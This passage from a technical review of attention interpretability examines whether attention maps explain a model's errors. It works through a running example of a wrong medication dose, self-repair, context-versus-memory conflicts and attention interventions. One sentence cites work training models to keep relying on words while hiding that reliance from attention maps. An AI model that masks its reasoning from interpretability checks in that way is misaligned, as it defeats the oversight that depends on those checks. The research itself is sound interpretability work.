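Feed-forward activity can also differ between right and wrong answers when the attention maps are nearly the same. Rana (2026, *Semantic Gravity Wells*) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word. For example, it had to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". The table covers prompts where the model had at least an 80 per cent chance of producing the forbidden word without the ban.

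| Average at the point of answering | Model used the word | Model avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the forbidden word in the instruction | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Attention on "Do not" | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Attention on the question | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| Last attention block's contribution to the word's score | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Last feed-forward block's contribution | +12.4 | +9.7 |

These attention figures are averages over heads, so opposite shifts in different heads could cancel out. The feed-forward blocks also work on a residual stream that already contains the output of earlier attention, so their stronger effect could come from that earlier attention.

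Rana's patching experiments give limited evidence about where the model suppresses a forbidden word. Replacing one layer's attention output at the answer position with the output from a run without the ban changed the word's probability by at most 0.10. Replacing the whole residual stream after the last layer raised it by 0.38 in the successful cases, but that result is automatic because the patch reproduces the run without the ban. More informatively, the same replacement two layers earlier raised the probability by no more than 0.07. The last two layers could therefore still suppress the word, using what other positions held about the instruction.

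A tally of contributions means little without a comparison. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) finds that thousands of components pushed down the scores of tokens that lost out to another token. But the balance of negative and positive contributions was almost the same for a comparison token from the model's top fifty candidates. A long list of components that lower the score of "5" would not show that the model had specifically rejected 5 mg, because the list for "20" might look much the same.

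### Self-repair

Disabling part of a model often does less damage than its direct contribution would suggest. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled single attention layers and found that other layers compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

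If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model compensates for the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda replaced heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text and found self-repair in many later layers across several model families. Because the amount varied greatly from token to token, and the score sometimes rose when a head was missing, no fixed correction can convert a head's direct contribution into its effect on the output.

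Part of self-repair is plain arithmetic. Before the model computes its vocabulary scores, it divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, which enlarges everything that remains. With S′ as the factor after removal, the change in a score is:

(S/S′ − 1) · old score + (S/S′) · change in the head's contribution

For a score of 10, a contribution of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, this gives a change of 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough indication, that rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct contribution on average. Rescaling matters much less for the choice between two doses. It multiplies both scores by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order, and a ratio of 1.02 changes an answer margin of 0.520 by only about 0.01.

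Other self-repair comes from components that normally work against each other. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the subtraction also disappears, so the score falls by only 0.3. The usual test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that lower the score for "Mary" account for 39 per cent of self-repair on this task in GPT-2 Small.

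Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured what contributed to the compensation on the same task in the larger GPT-2 XL. After they disabled the ten most important heads that retrieve the name, the rest of the model recovered 0.97 of the lost margin. The suppressing heads contributed 0.32 of this by subtracting less, and changes in other heads and feed-forward blocks contributed 0.51. Most of the remainder came from rescaling.

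Backup heads are hard to find by disabling heads one at a time. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), this test barely separated eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small from the other heads, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Measuring how much each head's effect grew when the main heads were disabled raised the AUC to 0.94.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that apparent "repair" comes from later components that already oppose a signal in the undamaged model, and oppose it less as it weakens, rather than from a reaction to damage. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on only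 after serious damage would show no response at first and then a sudden one. Of 81 components, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The researchers studied a one-word verdict, so longer answers may behave differently, although seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same rule.

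Their result matters for attention reallocation, which usually weakens a head's contribution without removing it. In the earlier three-token example, the typing error changed a head's contribution to the answer margin from 0.420 to −0.233. Now add a later neuron that always contributes −0.4 times as much as the head, and let everything else contribute 0.268 in both runs:

clean: 0.420 − 0.168 + 0.268 = 0.520

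with error: −0.233 + 0.093 + 0.268 = 0.128

The clean margin and the shift in attention are the same as before. Without the neuron, the margin fell to −0.133 and the summary gave 50 mg, but now the summary still gives 5 mg.

Larger models may have less of this protection. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the margin. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and slightly more. In the largest, with 12 billion, the margin still fell by about 0.38. The suppressing heads normally subtracted 1.1 from the margin in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so reducing their suppression could restore less of the margin there. These results come from one task and from models far smaller than the current leading ones.

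### Recovery from typing errors

Models often recover from typing errors too, which damage the input but leave the model's components intact. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) shuffled letters inside words, deleted words or replaced them in prompts for five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Misspellings did less harm than deletions and replacements. To find where the damage mattered, they copied vectors from the clean run into the corrupted one. In early layers, copying vectors at the damaged words had the largest effect on the right answer's score. In later layers, copying them at undamaged words mattered more, and the effect was eventually concentrated at the position that produces the answer.

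The change was clearest in a ten-layer model without feed-forward blocks, which Garg and Beck trained on number sequences. In its first layer, patching a damaged position had about 20 times the effect of patching another position, but a few layers later it had almost no effect. If the clinician's model behaves similarly, restoring the clean vector at "currnet" in a late layer would change little, even if the typing error caused the wrong dose, because other positions would already hold the error's effects.

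Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, report a related pattern in Pythia-410M. They removed attention's output at all positions before the last, from a chosen layer onwards. Predictions at those positions generally changed less when the removal started at a later layer. But they show results for only two prompts, and starting later also removes attention's output from fewer layers.

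### From scores to a token

The model computes attention before it draws a token, so the draw can't affect attention in that step. If the next token in a dose is "5" with probability 0.55 and "50" with probability 0.45, two runs on the same prompt will print different doses about half the time (2 · 0.55 · 0.45 = 0.495), even though their attention is identical up to that point. Attention can help explain those probabilities, but not why one run printed "5" and the other "50", because that depended on a random number.

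This also limits what we can infer from a single wrong summary. In the three-token example without the extra neuron, the typing error raised the chance of "50" from 37 to 53 per cent. If we paired each run containing the error with a clean run that used the same random number, about 37 of every 53 wrong summaries would also have been wrong with the clean prompt. The shift in attention could account for the other 16, but nothing in a wrong summary shows which group it belongs to.

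Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but small numerical differences can still change the output. Rana found that processing the same prompt in different batches changed next-token probabilities by a median of 0.003, by at least 0.04 in a tenth of cases, and by as much as 0.18. If two doses had probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, a shift of just over 0.05 from the first to the second would change which one greedy decoding picks.

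Samples that agree may still have been produced in different ways. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) drew 500 distinct answers from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they estimated how the model's internal features of the prompt had raised or lowered the scores of the answer's tokens. Some answers with similar meanings depended on different features, and some with different meanings depended on similar ones. Two summaries that both give 5 mg could likewise draw on different parts of the report. However, the features came from feed-forward blocks, not attention, and some of the differences may reflect wording, because the estimates are based on token scores and paraphrases contain different tokens.

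The random draw makes it especially hard to detect errors from attention. A detector that uses attention from the step that produced the dose must score "5" and "50" the same, since both draws came from the same attention map. Matys and colleagues therefore use attention from the following step, a choice they present as a hypothesis. The choice may matter less in their detector than elsewhere, because each prediction averages attention over eight consecutive tokens and moving by one step replaces only one of them.

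### When the wrong word moves the attention

Attention computed after the model has written a wrong token can reflect that error but can't have caused it. Suppose the typing error has no effect on a head when the model chooses the dose. In both runs, the head gives 0.5 of its attention to the sentence with 5 mg, 0.2 to the sentence with 50 mg, the old dose, and 0.3 to everything else. By chance, one run samples "5" and the other "50". Both summaries then say when the patient started taking that dose. In the run with "50", the 50 mg sentence is now the better match, so the head gives it 0.5 of its attention and the 5 mg sentence 0.2, with 0.3 still going to everything else.

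The reallocation measure r_u is 0 where the model chose the dose and 0.066 nats in the next clause. The attention moved because the dose was wrong. Averaged over the whole summary, attention to the old dose is higher in the wrong summary, and a reader could easily mistake this for the cause of the error.

Timing rules out some of these mistakes, since a token can't affect attention that came before it. A shift in attention just before the dose can't be caused by the dose, but it may be caused by earlier words. If one summary begins "The dose is" and the other "The dose was", the past tense could draw attention to the old dose. The safest comparison is of attention just before the first token where the two outputs differ. That token may come very early, since the gap between runs in Jiang and colleagues' experiments usually peaked within the first few tokens.

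### Free generation and teacher forcing

Teacher forcing can separate the two directions. The researcher inserts each dose after each version of the prompt and measures attention in the next clause. The invented numbers below show the attention on the sentence with the old dose.

| Dose inserted in the summary | Clean prompt | Prompt with error |
|---|---|---|
| "5" | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| "50" | 0.50 | 0.52 |

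With the dose held fixed, the typing error adds only 0.02. Changing the dose adds 0.30 with either prompt. In free generation, the typing error also makes "50" more common. With the chances from before, 37 and 53 per cent, the average attention on the old dose is:

clean: 0.63 · 0.20 + 0.37 · 0.50 = 0.311

with error: 0.47 · 0.22 + 0.53 · 0.52 = 0.379

The difference is 0.068, more than three times the 0.02 effect under teacher forcing. The other 0.048 comes from additional wrong doses already in the summary. Free generation gives the total effect of the typing error on attention but mixes causes of the wrong dose with its consequences. Teacher forcing removes the feedback, which is part of what happened, so a researcher who used only a reference summary with 5 mg would miss the 0.048.

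The choice of fixed text also matters because text from another source can put the model in states it wouldn't have reached by itself. When a decoder-only model reprocesses its own output after the same prompt, it repeats the computation that produced the text, apart from small numerical differences. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They measured how closely similarities between the model's hidden states matched similarities between the images. This match changed in a regular pattern as the model wrote a preamble, repeated the caption, recalled facts and described the scene.

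The pattern disappeared when Qwen3 processed text that another model, OLMo3-7B-Think, had written for the same captions. This may be partly because the content differed. For example, OLMo3 placed an Irish power station in Ontario, which conflicts with what Qwen3 wrote about it. Still, the reference summaries that Li and colleagues used in training were not the model's own text either. For the wrong dose, using the model's own correct and wrong summaries as the fixed texts would be closer to the original events.

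### The prompt's influence later in the text

The source can strongly influence the output even as attention to it falls during generation, because the generated text carries information from it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average hidden state over 128 generated tokens matched the images much better than the average over the prompt (0.410 against 0.184, where 1 is a perfect match). It also matched them better than the hidden state at any single generated token, so the useful information was spread across the answer.

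The wording of the generated text can have its own effect. When the researchers inserted "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer, the match with the images rose sharply before the model had written anything specific to the scene. This was measured in hidden states, so it doesn't show how strongly any earlier token affected the next one.

A later sentence in the patient's summary might say "Continue 50 mg". When the model writes that dose, a head could put 0.60 of its attention on the "50" already in the summary and only 0.05 on the report. The attention map would make it look as if the model had ignored the report, although the number came from there. Replacing the first "50" with "5" and letting the model continue would show whether the later sentence uses the 5 in the edited summary or the 50 in the report.

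## What the language modelling objective leaves open

The last item on Li and colleagues' list of influences on the output is the language modelling objective, the quantity that training minimises. For a text of T tokens, it is the average negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ_t ln p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

Here x_t is the token at position t, θ is the set of learned parameters, and p_θ is the probability the model assigns. If the next token in a training text is "5" and the model gives it a probability of 0.63, the loss at that position is −ln 0.63, or 0.46. If the probability is 0.47, the loss is 0.76. Attention weights affect the loss only through these probabilities. Training adjusts the query and key matrices along with the other parameters, but no term in the formula specifies where a head should attend.

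Value vectors and decoder steps are part of every run, whereas the objective acted earlier, by shaping the parameters. The clinician's two runs use the same parameters, so training alone can't explain the difference between them. It can help explain why this model turns a typing error into a wrong dose when another model doesn't. To test that, researchers have to compare models with different training, because patching one run into another doesn't change the parameters.

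In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three small models before and after instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and answers. They gave the models false statements such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". The models followed the false statement in 65 to 87 per cent of cases before tuning and in 22 to 37 per cent afterwards. Much the same attention heads mattered in both versions, but their influence had shifted towards stored knowledge. When a longer, coherent passage made the same false claim, the tuned models still followed it in at least 88 per cent of cases.

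### Right and wrong answers from stored regularities

A model can lower its loss in any way that makes the right token more probable. Suppose that 80 per cent of the training texts about a drug give the dose as 50 mg and the rest give 5 mg, and that each text contains a report that settles which is right. A model that learned only these frequencies would have an average loss of 0.50 at the dose, while one that always used the report correctly would have a loss of 0. Training therefore favours using the report. But if 99 per cent of the texts gave 50 mg, the frequencies alone would bring the loss down to 0.056, and using the report would reduce it very little further.

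A model with a stored preference for "50" could give the right dose without using the report. If the patient really takes 50 mg, the model's heads may attend to the sentence that states the dose, even though the stored preference would have produced "50" anyway. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) makes the general point that a model does not need the context when it has already learned the answer in pretraining.

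The same preference can also override the report. Suppose the heads that attend to the report add 1.6 to the answer margin in favour of 5 mg, and the stored preference subtracts the log-odds of the more common dose, 50 mg. If the stored preference gives 50 mg a probability of 80 per cent, it subtracts ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and the model still favours 5 mg by 0.21. If the probability is 99 per cent, it subtracts 4.60, and the model writes 50 mg in the summary even though the attention is the same.

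Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that read the prompt and heads that recall stored knowledge. They traced an answer's score back to each head in two situations. In one, the model took its answer from a passage that contradicted what it had learned, such as one describing the boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter. In the other, it answered correctly without a passage. They labelled the 100 heads whose contribution rose most with the passage "in-context" and the 100 whose contribution rose most without it "parametric".

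Disabling 20 heads from the relevant group in Llama 3.1 lowered performance by 14 to 64 per cent, depending on the test, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. Disabling 20 in-context heads lowered performance about as much as disabling 100 heads chosen by an older method based on attention maps. Without the parametric heads, the model was slightly better at following passages that contradicted what it had learned in training, which suggests that those heads normally reduce the passage's influence on the answer.

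The two groups are not fully separate. Removing in-context heads also hurt answers without a passage, probably because some of these heads process the question. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role can reverse. Two of the four heads in Gemma-2b that most strongly supported a one-sentence contradiction had the opposite effect when a coherent passage made the claim. They also argue, from a simplified theoretical model, that standard training encourages heads to serve both purposes. A head's role on one prompt is therefore weak evidence of its role on another.

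Kahardipraja and colleagues could still tell where an answer came from. A simple classifier that used the copying heads' outputs distinguished between answers taken from the passage and stored answers, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.98 across three models. When they weighted these heads' attention maps by how strongly each head supported the answer token, the maps located the source token in 84 to 97 per cent of cases. Attention was a good guide to the source here, but only when combined with the heads' outputs.

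A model can also attend to information and then lose it before the output. Drawing on earlier work, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Copying heads can fail to retain what they attended to, or feed-forward blocks can overwrite it with stored knowledge.

How often a model answers from memory rather than from the prompt varies a great deal. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. In 17 of the models, the memorised answer was clearly more likely for countries that people write about more often. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect. Wording mattered more: in Qwen3-14B, changing only the form of the question moved the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. Later training made memorised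 answers less common in Qwen3 models but more common in one version of Ministral. The shift that Pandere and colleagues found in three models may therefore not be general.

A patient's dose also differs from a capital city, because the training text contains only a usual dose, not this patient's. According to *Task Matters* (2025), conflicts between context and memory have little effect on tasks that need little stored knowledge. Copying a dose from a report should be closer to those tasks, so experiments with capitals probably overstate the risk.

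### Different attention, similar loss

In the earlier example with value vectors, the head added 1.6 to the margin in the clean run. A head that put half as much weight on each dose, and the rest on the start token, would add the same 1.6 if each dose contributed twice as much at full weight. The loss at this position would be the same for both heads.

To have the same loss throughout training, two models would have to match like this on every text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that this is possible for a simple artificial language of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict the next closing bracket, a model needs to know which opening bracket is still unmatched. An intuitive solution is to attend to that bracket, but a two-layer model can also solve the task with equal attention on every token,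 as long as the contributions of matched pairs cancel out and the later feed-forward layers can decode what remains.

Ordinary training also produced varied attention patterns. Wen, Liu and colleagues trained small models from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their attention matrices on one test string. The difference averaged 2.20 to 2.27, compared with 2.85 for random patterns, although every model predicted the last bracket with at least 97 per cent accuracy. When the researchers restricted the first layer to passing on only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. A model's design can therefore remove much of the variation that the objective allows.

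Attention patterns vary less in models trained on ordinary text. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained GPT-like models of up to 124 million parameters, changing only the random start. For each head, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another run. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity in an eight-layer model was about 1.0 in the first layer but 0.70 in the fifth. Similarity also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. Changing the optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) made heads in the deeper models much more consistent across runs but barely changed perplexity, which is e to the power of the loss.

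Some features recur across training runs. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads that write to it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps across random starts, though the specific heads and layers varied. This fits the 2019 comparison of classifiers trained from different random starts, which found attention stable on some tasks and not on others.

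### Which parts of the context the answer needs

*Learning What Matters* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether equally good models that differ in attention still depend on the same parts of the text, using artificial tasks in which the right evidence is known. Each context had 32 blocks of eight tokens, and each block held one record, a key with a value. The model then had to give the value for one queried key. In the "latest write" task, several records gave different values for the same key and only the last was correct, as in a report that lists both an old and a current dose.

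Allchin trained five small models (10.7 million parameters each) from different random starts and froze them. To mask a block, he added −10,000 to the attention scores of its tokens, in every layer and for every position outside the block. This reduces their weights to almost 0 without moving any token. When only one record matched the query, masking it changed the answer in 98 per cent of the cases the model had solved, while masking another block chosen at random never did.

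He then defined two sets of blocks for each example:

- The measured evidence set contained every block that could preserve the answer on its own. If no block could, it contained every block whose masking changed the answer.
- The attention set was the smallest set that received 90 per cent of the attention on the context from the position where the model answers.

The attention set contained 13 to 15 of the 32 blocks, depending on the model, while the evidence set contained 1.4 to 1.6. On the latest-write task, the attention set included at least one obsolete record in every example for all five models. In Allchin's interpretation, attention retrieves everything that matches the key, and later layers determine which value is current. Attention to the sentence with 50 mg may likewise be a normal step towards the answer "5".

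The 90 per cent threshold probably accounts for part of the difference in size, since many tiny weights add up. When only one record matched the query, the block with the most attention was the right one in 99 per cent of solved examples.

The next table shows the average Jaccard overlap between different models' sets for the same examples. An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical.

| Task | Attention sets | Evidence sets |
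|---|---|---|
| One matching record | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Latest of several records | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Two copies of the right record | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Four copies of the right record | 0.46 | 0.90 |

The evidence sets agreed about twice as well. But when Allchin kept only the three blocks with the most attention, these agreed across models about as well as the evidence sets, with an overlap of 0.76. Much of the disagreement must therefore come from the many weakly attended blocks. Even the top three blocks were not limited to what the answer needed. On the latest-write task, they usually included an obsolete record.

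In another task, the queried record pointed to a second record, which pointed to a third containing the answer. Four of the five models learned this task to at least 95 per cent accuracy. Allchin trained small selector networks to choose three blocks and masked the rest. Selectors trained to imitate attention at the answer position preserved between 36 and 98 per cent of the answers, depending on which model's attention they imitated. The weak selectors left out the middle record, which the model had already used at an earlier position. Selectors trained on the known evidence preserved at least 99 per cent of the answers with every model.

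This failure came from looking only at the answer position. When Allchin traced attention backwards through the layers, selectors trained on the result preserved 98 to 99 per cent. But on the latest-write task, the same trace kept an obsolete record in at least 91 per cent of examples.

Larger, publicly available models behaved similarly on short sentences with conflicting facts. Each context had 16 records, of which one was current and two were obsolete. The attention columns include only correct answers. Because the first record acts as an attention sink, the last column leaves out cases where an obsolete record came first.

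| Model | Correct answers | An obsolete record got more attention than the current one | Same, without the sink cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99% | 58% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 43% | 29% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 100% | 72% | 65% |

Masking the current record changed the answer every time, although another record often received more attention. Yi answered every question correctly even though its attention was often on the wrong record. Gemma-2-9B answered 56 per cent correctly, and masking all but two well-chosen records raised this to at least 98 per cent. Obsolete records can therefore reduce one model's accuracy without affecting another's.

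The masking method shows which blocks an answer depends on, but not how the model uses them. On the three-record task, a model that could see only the last record often copied its value, so a set could be sufficient without containing the whole chain. On a counting task, keeping just the blocks to be counted wasn't enough for the model to answer. The evidence sets come mostly from small models and artificial records, so they may not be as stable on long clinical reports.

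### Training attention directly

An obvious reply is that developers don't have to leave attention open. They could add a term to the objective that rewards attention to the right sentence:

total loss = L(θ) − λ · ln(attention mass on the right sentence)

A larger λ gives the new term more influence. Researchers have trained attention on marked evidence regions in a similar way, and such a term can change the attention map, but it doesn't guarantee that the model relies more on the sentence. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models to put very little attention on words that they continued to rely on. Attention could also rise without the model relying more on the words that receive it. If training doubled the weight on the current dose from 0.3 to 0.6 while its contribution at full weight fell from 4 to 2, the head would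 still add 1.2 to the margin.

Wen, Liu and colleagues improved their bracket models by adding a training term that penalised changes in the output when they put matched brackets in front of a string, since those brackets shouldn't affect what follows. The models' attention came closer to the balance the theory requires, and accuracy improved on strings about 16 times longer than those in training. This shows that solutions with similar results on the training data can differ on other inputs. But the term acted on outputs, so the improvement can't be credited to attention alone.

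For the dose, developers would have to show that the model relies more on the dose sentence as well as attending to it more. After the new training, replacing 5 mg with 7 mg in the report should make the summary say 7 mg more often than before, and masking that sentence should lower the answer margin by more. They would also need a control model with the same amount of extra training and an equally strong term that directs attention to an irrelevant sentence. If the control made just as few dose errors, the improvement would have come from something other than attending to the right sentence.

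## Experiments that change attention on purpose

Training a model to attend elsewhere changes its parameters, so it is hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from attention alone. A more direct test is to keep the parameters fixed, change the attention weights while the model runs, and check whether the output changes.

### Blocking, biasing and transplanting

Blocking removes attention to chosen tokens. A researcher can set those tokens' scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which raises the other weights so that they sum to one. Setting the chosen tokens' weights to zero after the softmax instead leaves the other weights unchanged and usually shrinks the head's output.

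Biasing adds a constant δ to the scores of chosen tokens. If those tokens had attention mass m, they now have:

m · e^δ / (m · e^δ + 1 − m)

The proportions within the chosen group stay the same, as do the proportions among all other tokens.

Transplanting replaces the attention weights with those from another run, or from another point in the same run. It requires matching the tokens in the source to those in the target.

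None of the three interventions changes the text, the parameters or the altered layer's value vectors. But later layers receive that layer's altered output, so their queries, keys and values can all change.

The next table shows the results of applying each intervention to the head from the section on value vectors, in the run with the typing error. At full weight, the current dose adds 2 to the answer margin, the old dose subtracts 2, and the start token adds nothing.

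| Intervention | Current dose | Old dose | Start token | Head's contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Block the old dose before the softmax | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Add 1 to the score of the current dose | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Transplant the clean weights | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If the rest of the model adds nothing, any of the three interventions corrects the summary. Only the transplant uses weights that the typing error displaced. Blocking shows what would happen if the head had no access to the old dose, but it had access in both runs.

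### A bias towards function words

Attention between two tokens usually weakens as they get farther apart. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked whether this limits a model's use of earlier text. They averaged attention over all layers and heads and defined degradation as the percentage drop in this average from its value at a distance of five tokens. At 80 tokens, degradation was 92 per cent in GPT-2, 90 per cent in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82 per cent in OPT-1.3B.

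They hypothesised that function words (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks) act as relays, gathering information from nearby text and passing it on. If so, more attention to these words should help. They added the same δ, between 0.1 and 2, to the attention score of every function word in every layer and head. With δ at 2, attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16 per cent in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24 per cent in LLaMA-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139).

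| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | No significant gain (at best 0.33 points) |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | No significant gain |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Harm, up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | From a gain of 2.82 points to a loss of 1.53, depending on distance; about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive". In their view, function words help through the information in their hidden states, not through the amount of attention they receive.

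The experiment is too limited to support such a general claim. The models are small, and both LLaMA results rest on two seeds. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that this makes the harm on LLaMA-3B preliminary, but the same applies to the finding that the bias had no effect on LLaMA-1B. They also gave every head the same bias, whatever its role. They confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, whereas many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90.

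The shift was also surprisingly small. In a single softmax, a δ of 2 would raise an attention mass of 0.20 to 0.65. By the same formula, attention to function words would rise by only 16 to 24 per cent if they already had about 80 per cent of it. Changes in earlier layers may have offset some of the bias, but either way the effective intervention was much weaker than δ suggests.

The outcome measure is also a problem. The paper calls the effects behavioural but reports them in percentage points of degradation, which its methods section defines as a fall in attention. It is therefore unclear how much these effects show about the models' predictions.

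In a separate experiment that measured output, Dangal and Shakya gave models four invented facts separated by filler text and checked whether the right name ranked above the other three. With the target 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0 per cent of trials, LLaMA-1B in 58.5 per cent and GPT-2 in 10.0 per cent. OPT had the least degradation and the best retrieval, and GPT-2 had the most degradation and the worst retrieval, although Dangal and Shakya write that OPT's lead over LLaMA-1B is the opposite of what degradation would predict. Three models are too few to establish a link between degradation and retrieval, but these results don't count against one. The better evidence for their view is that OPT's success rate rose from 36 to 84 per cent as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while its attention fell. That comparison is also imperfect, because the spacing between the facts changed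 too.

Dangal and Shakya's positive evidence for hidden states comes from inserting commas. In GPT-2, inserting commas at likely clause boundaries lowered the probability of a target word by 0.007 at a distance of 80 tokens, while inserting randomly chosen words lowered it by 0.029. They argue that a new comma gives the model another position where it can compute, whereas the attention bias only redirects attention to existing positions. But the random words were also inserted in random places, so part of the difference could come from where the commas were, and a new comma changes the attention weights too.

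*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between attention and effect, though it varied the text instead of the weights. It compared five kinds of inserted text, and the kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. The attention figures are averages over the heads of one layer, so they could miss a few heads that mattered.

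### Moving attention within an image

Images make it easier to test whether the location of attention matters, because researchers can mark the region that contains the answer. In *Beyond Visual Memory*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce "latent tokens", which are vectors that don't correspond to words, before they answer a question about an image. In several of the models, attention to the image was much more concentrated while the model produced latent tokens than while it produced the answer.

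To test whether this concentration helped, they took questions that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but wrongly without them. They ran the model without latent tokens and, in the layers where concentration had differed most, changed how the answer tokens' attention was spread over the image while keeping its total the same. The table shows the percentage of these questions that each of three models then answered correctly with each attention pattern.

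| Attention over the image | MVH-SFT (45 questions) | MVH-RL (18 questions) | ILVR-Stage1 (78 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transplanted from the latent tokens | 47 | 39 | 36 |
| Equally concentrated, random locations | 42 | 33 | 33 |
| On the region with the answer | 60 | 56 | 49 |

Changing only the attention corrected many answers. However, the transplant did only 3 to 6 points better than using random locations, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. Guo and colleagues therefore conclude that the transplanted attention had a causal effect, but do not conclude that its location was responsible.

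The recovery also looks more impressive than it is because the test includes only questions the model got wrong without latent tokens, which is why the first row contains zeros. If a question has four options, a model that drops its wrong answer and picks another at random will be right a third of the time. With random locations, the model did about that well, or slightly better. Some of the recovery may therefore come from any disturbance that makes the model change its wrong answer.

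Directing attention to the right region recovered 16 to 23 points more than directing it to random locations. This is the best sign here that location matters, although the samples are small. Even with this ideal attention, 40 to 51 per cent of the answers were wrong. So in the dose example, a head could attend perfectly to the sentence with 5 mg and the summary could still give 50 mg.

In *Attend to Evidence*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model called EASE, with an extra term that rewards attention to the image region supporting the answer. They compared it with DAPO, a model trained the same way but without that term. On 1,000 new examples, they suppressed attention to that region in the layer the term had trained, about two thirds of the way through the model, and spread the removed attention over the rest of the image. As a control, they removed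 an equal amount of attention from other regions. In a separate test, they masked the supporting region in the image itself and, as a control, masked an area of the same size and shape elsewhere.

| Model and intervention | Accuracy, unchanged | Accuracy, evidence region | Accuracy, control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE, attention suppressed | 82.3% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
| DAPO, attention suppressed | 79.0% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
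| EASE, image masked | 82.3% | 10.9% | 76.1% |
| DAPO, image masked | 79.0% | 19.6% | 73.4% |

Suppressing attention to the evidence lowered EASE's score by 6.1 points more than the control did, compared with 2.8 points for DAPO. Attention in this layer therefore affected performance, and the training increased that effect. Masking the region had a far larger effect, as expected, because a mask removes the evidence from every layer. When attention is suppressed in only one layer, the other layers can still use the evidence, and earlier layers may already have copied it to other positions. Hu and colleagues likewise don't treat the layer as a complete causal account.

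They also ran the kind of training control that a model for dose summaries would need. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 81.8 per cent on three benchmarks when trained with the correct regions as attention targets, 79.6 per cent without the attention term, and 76.2 per cent with randomly placed regions. Extra training on attention therefore helped only when the target regions were roughly correct. This doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights, because the training could also have changed the value vectors.

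### Changing attention at one step

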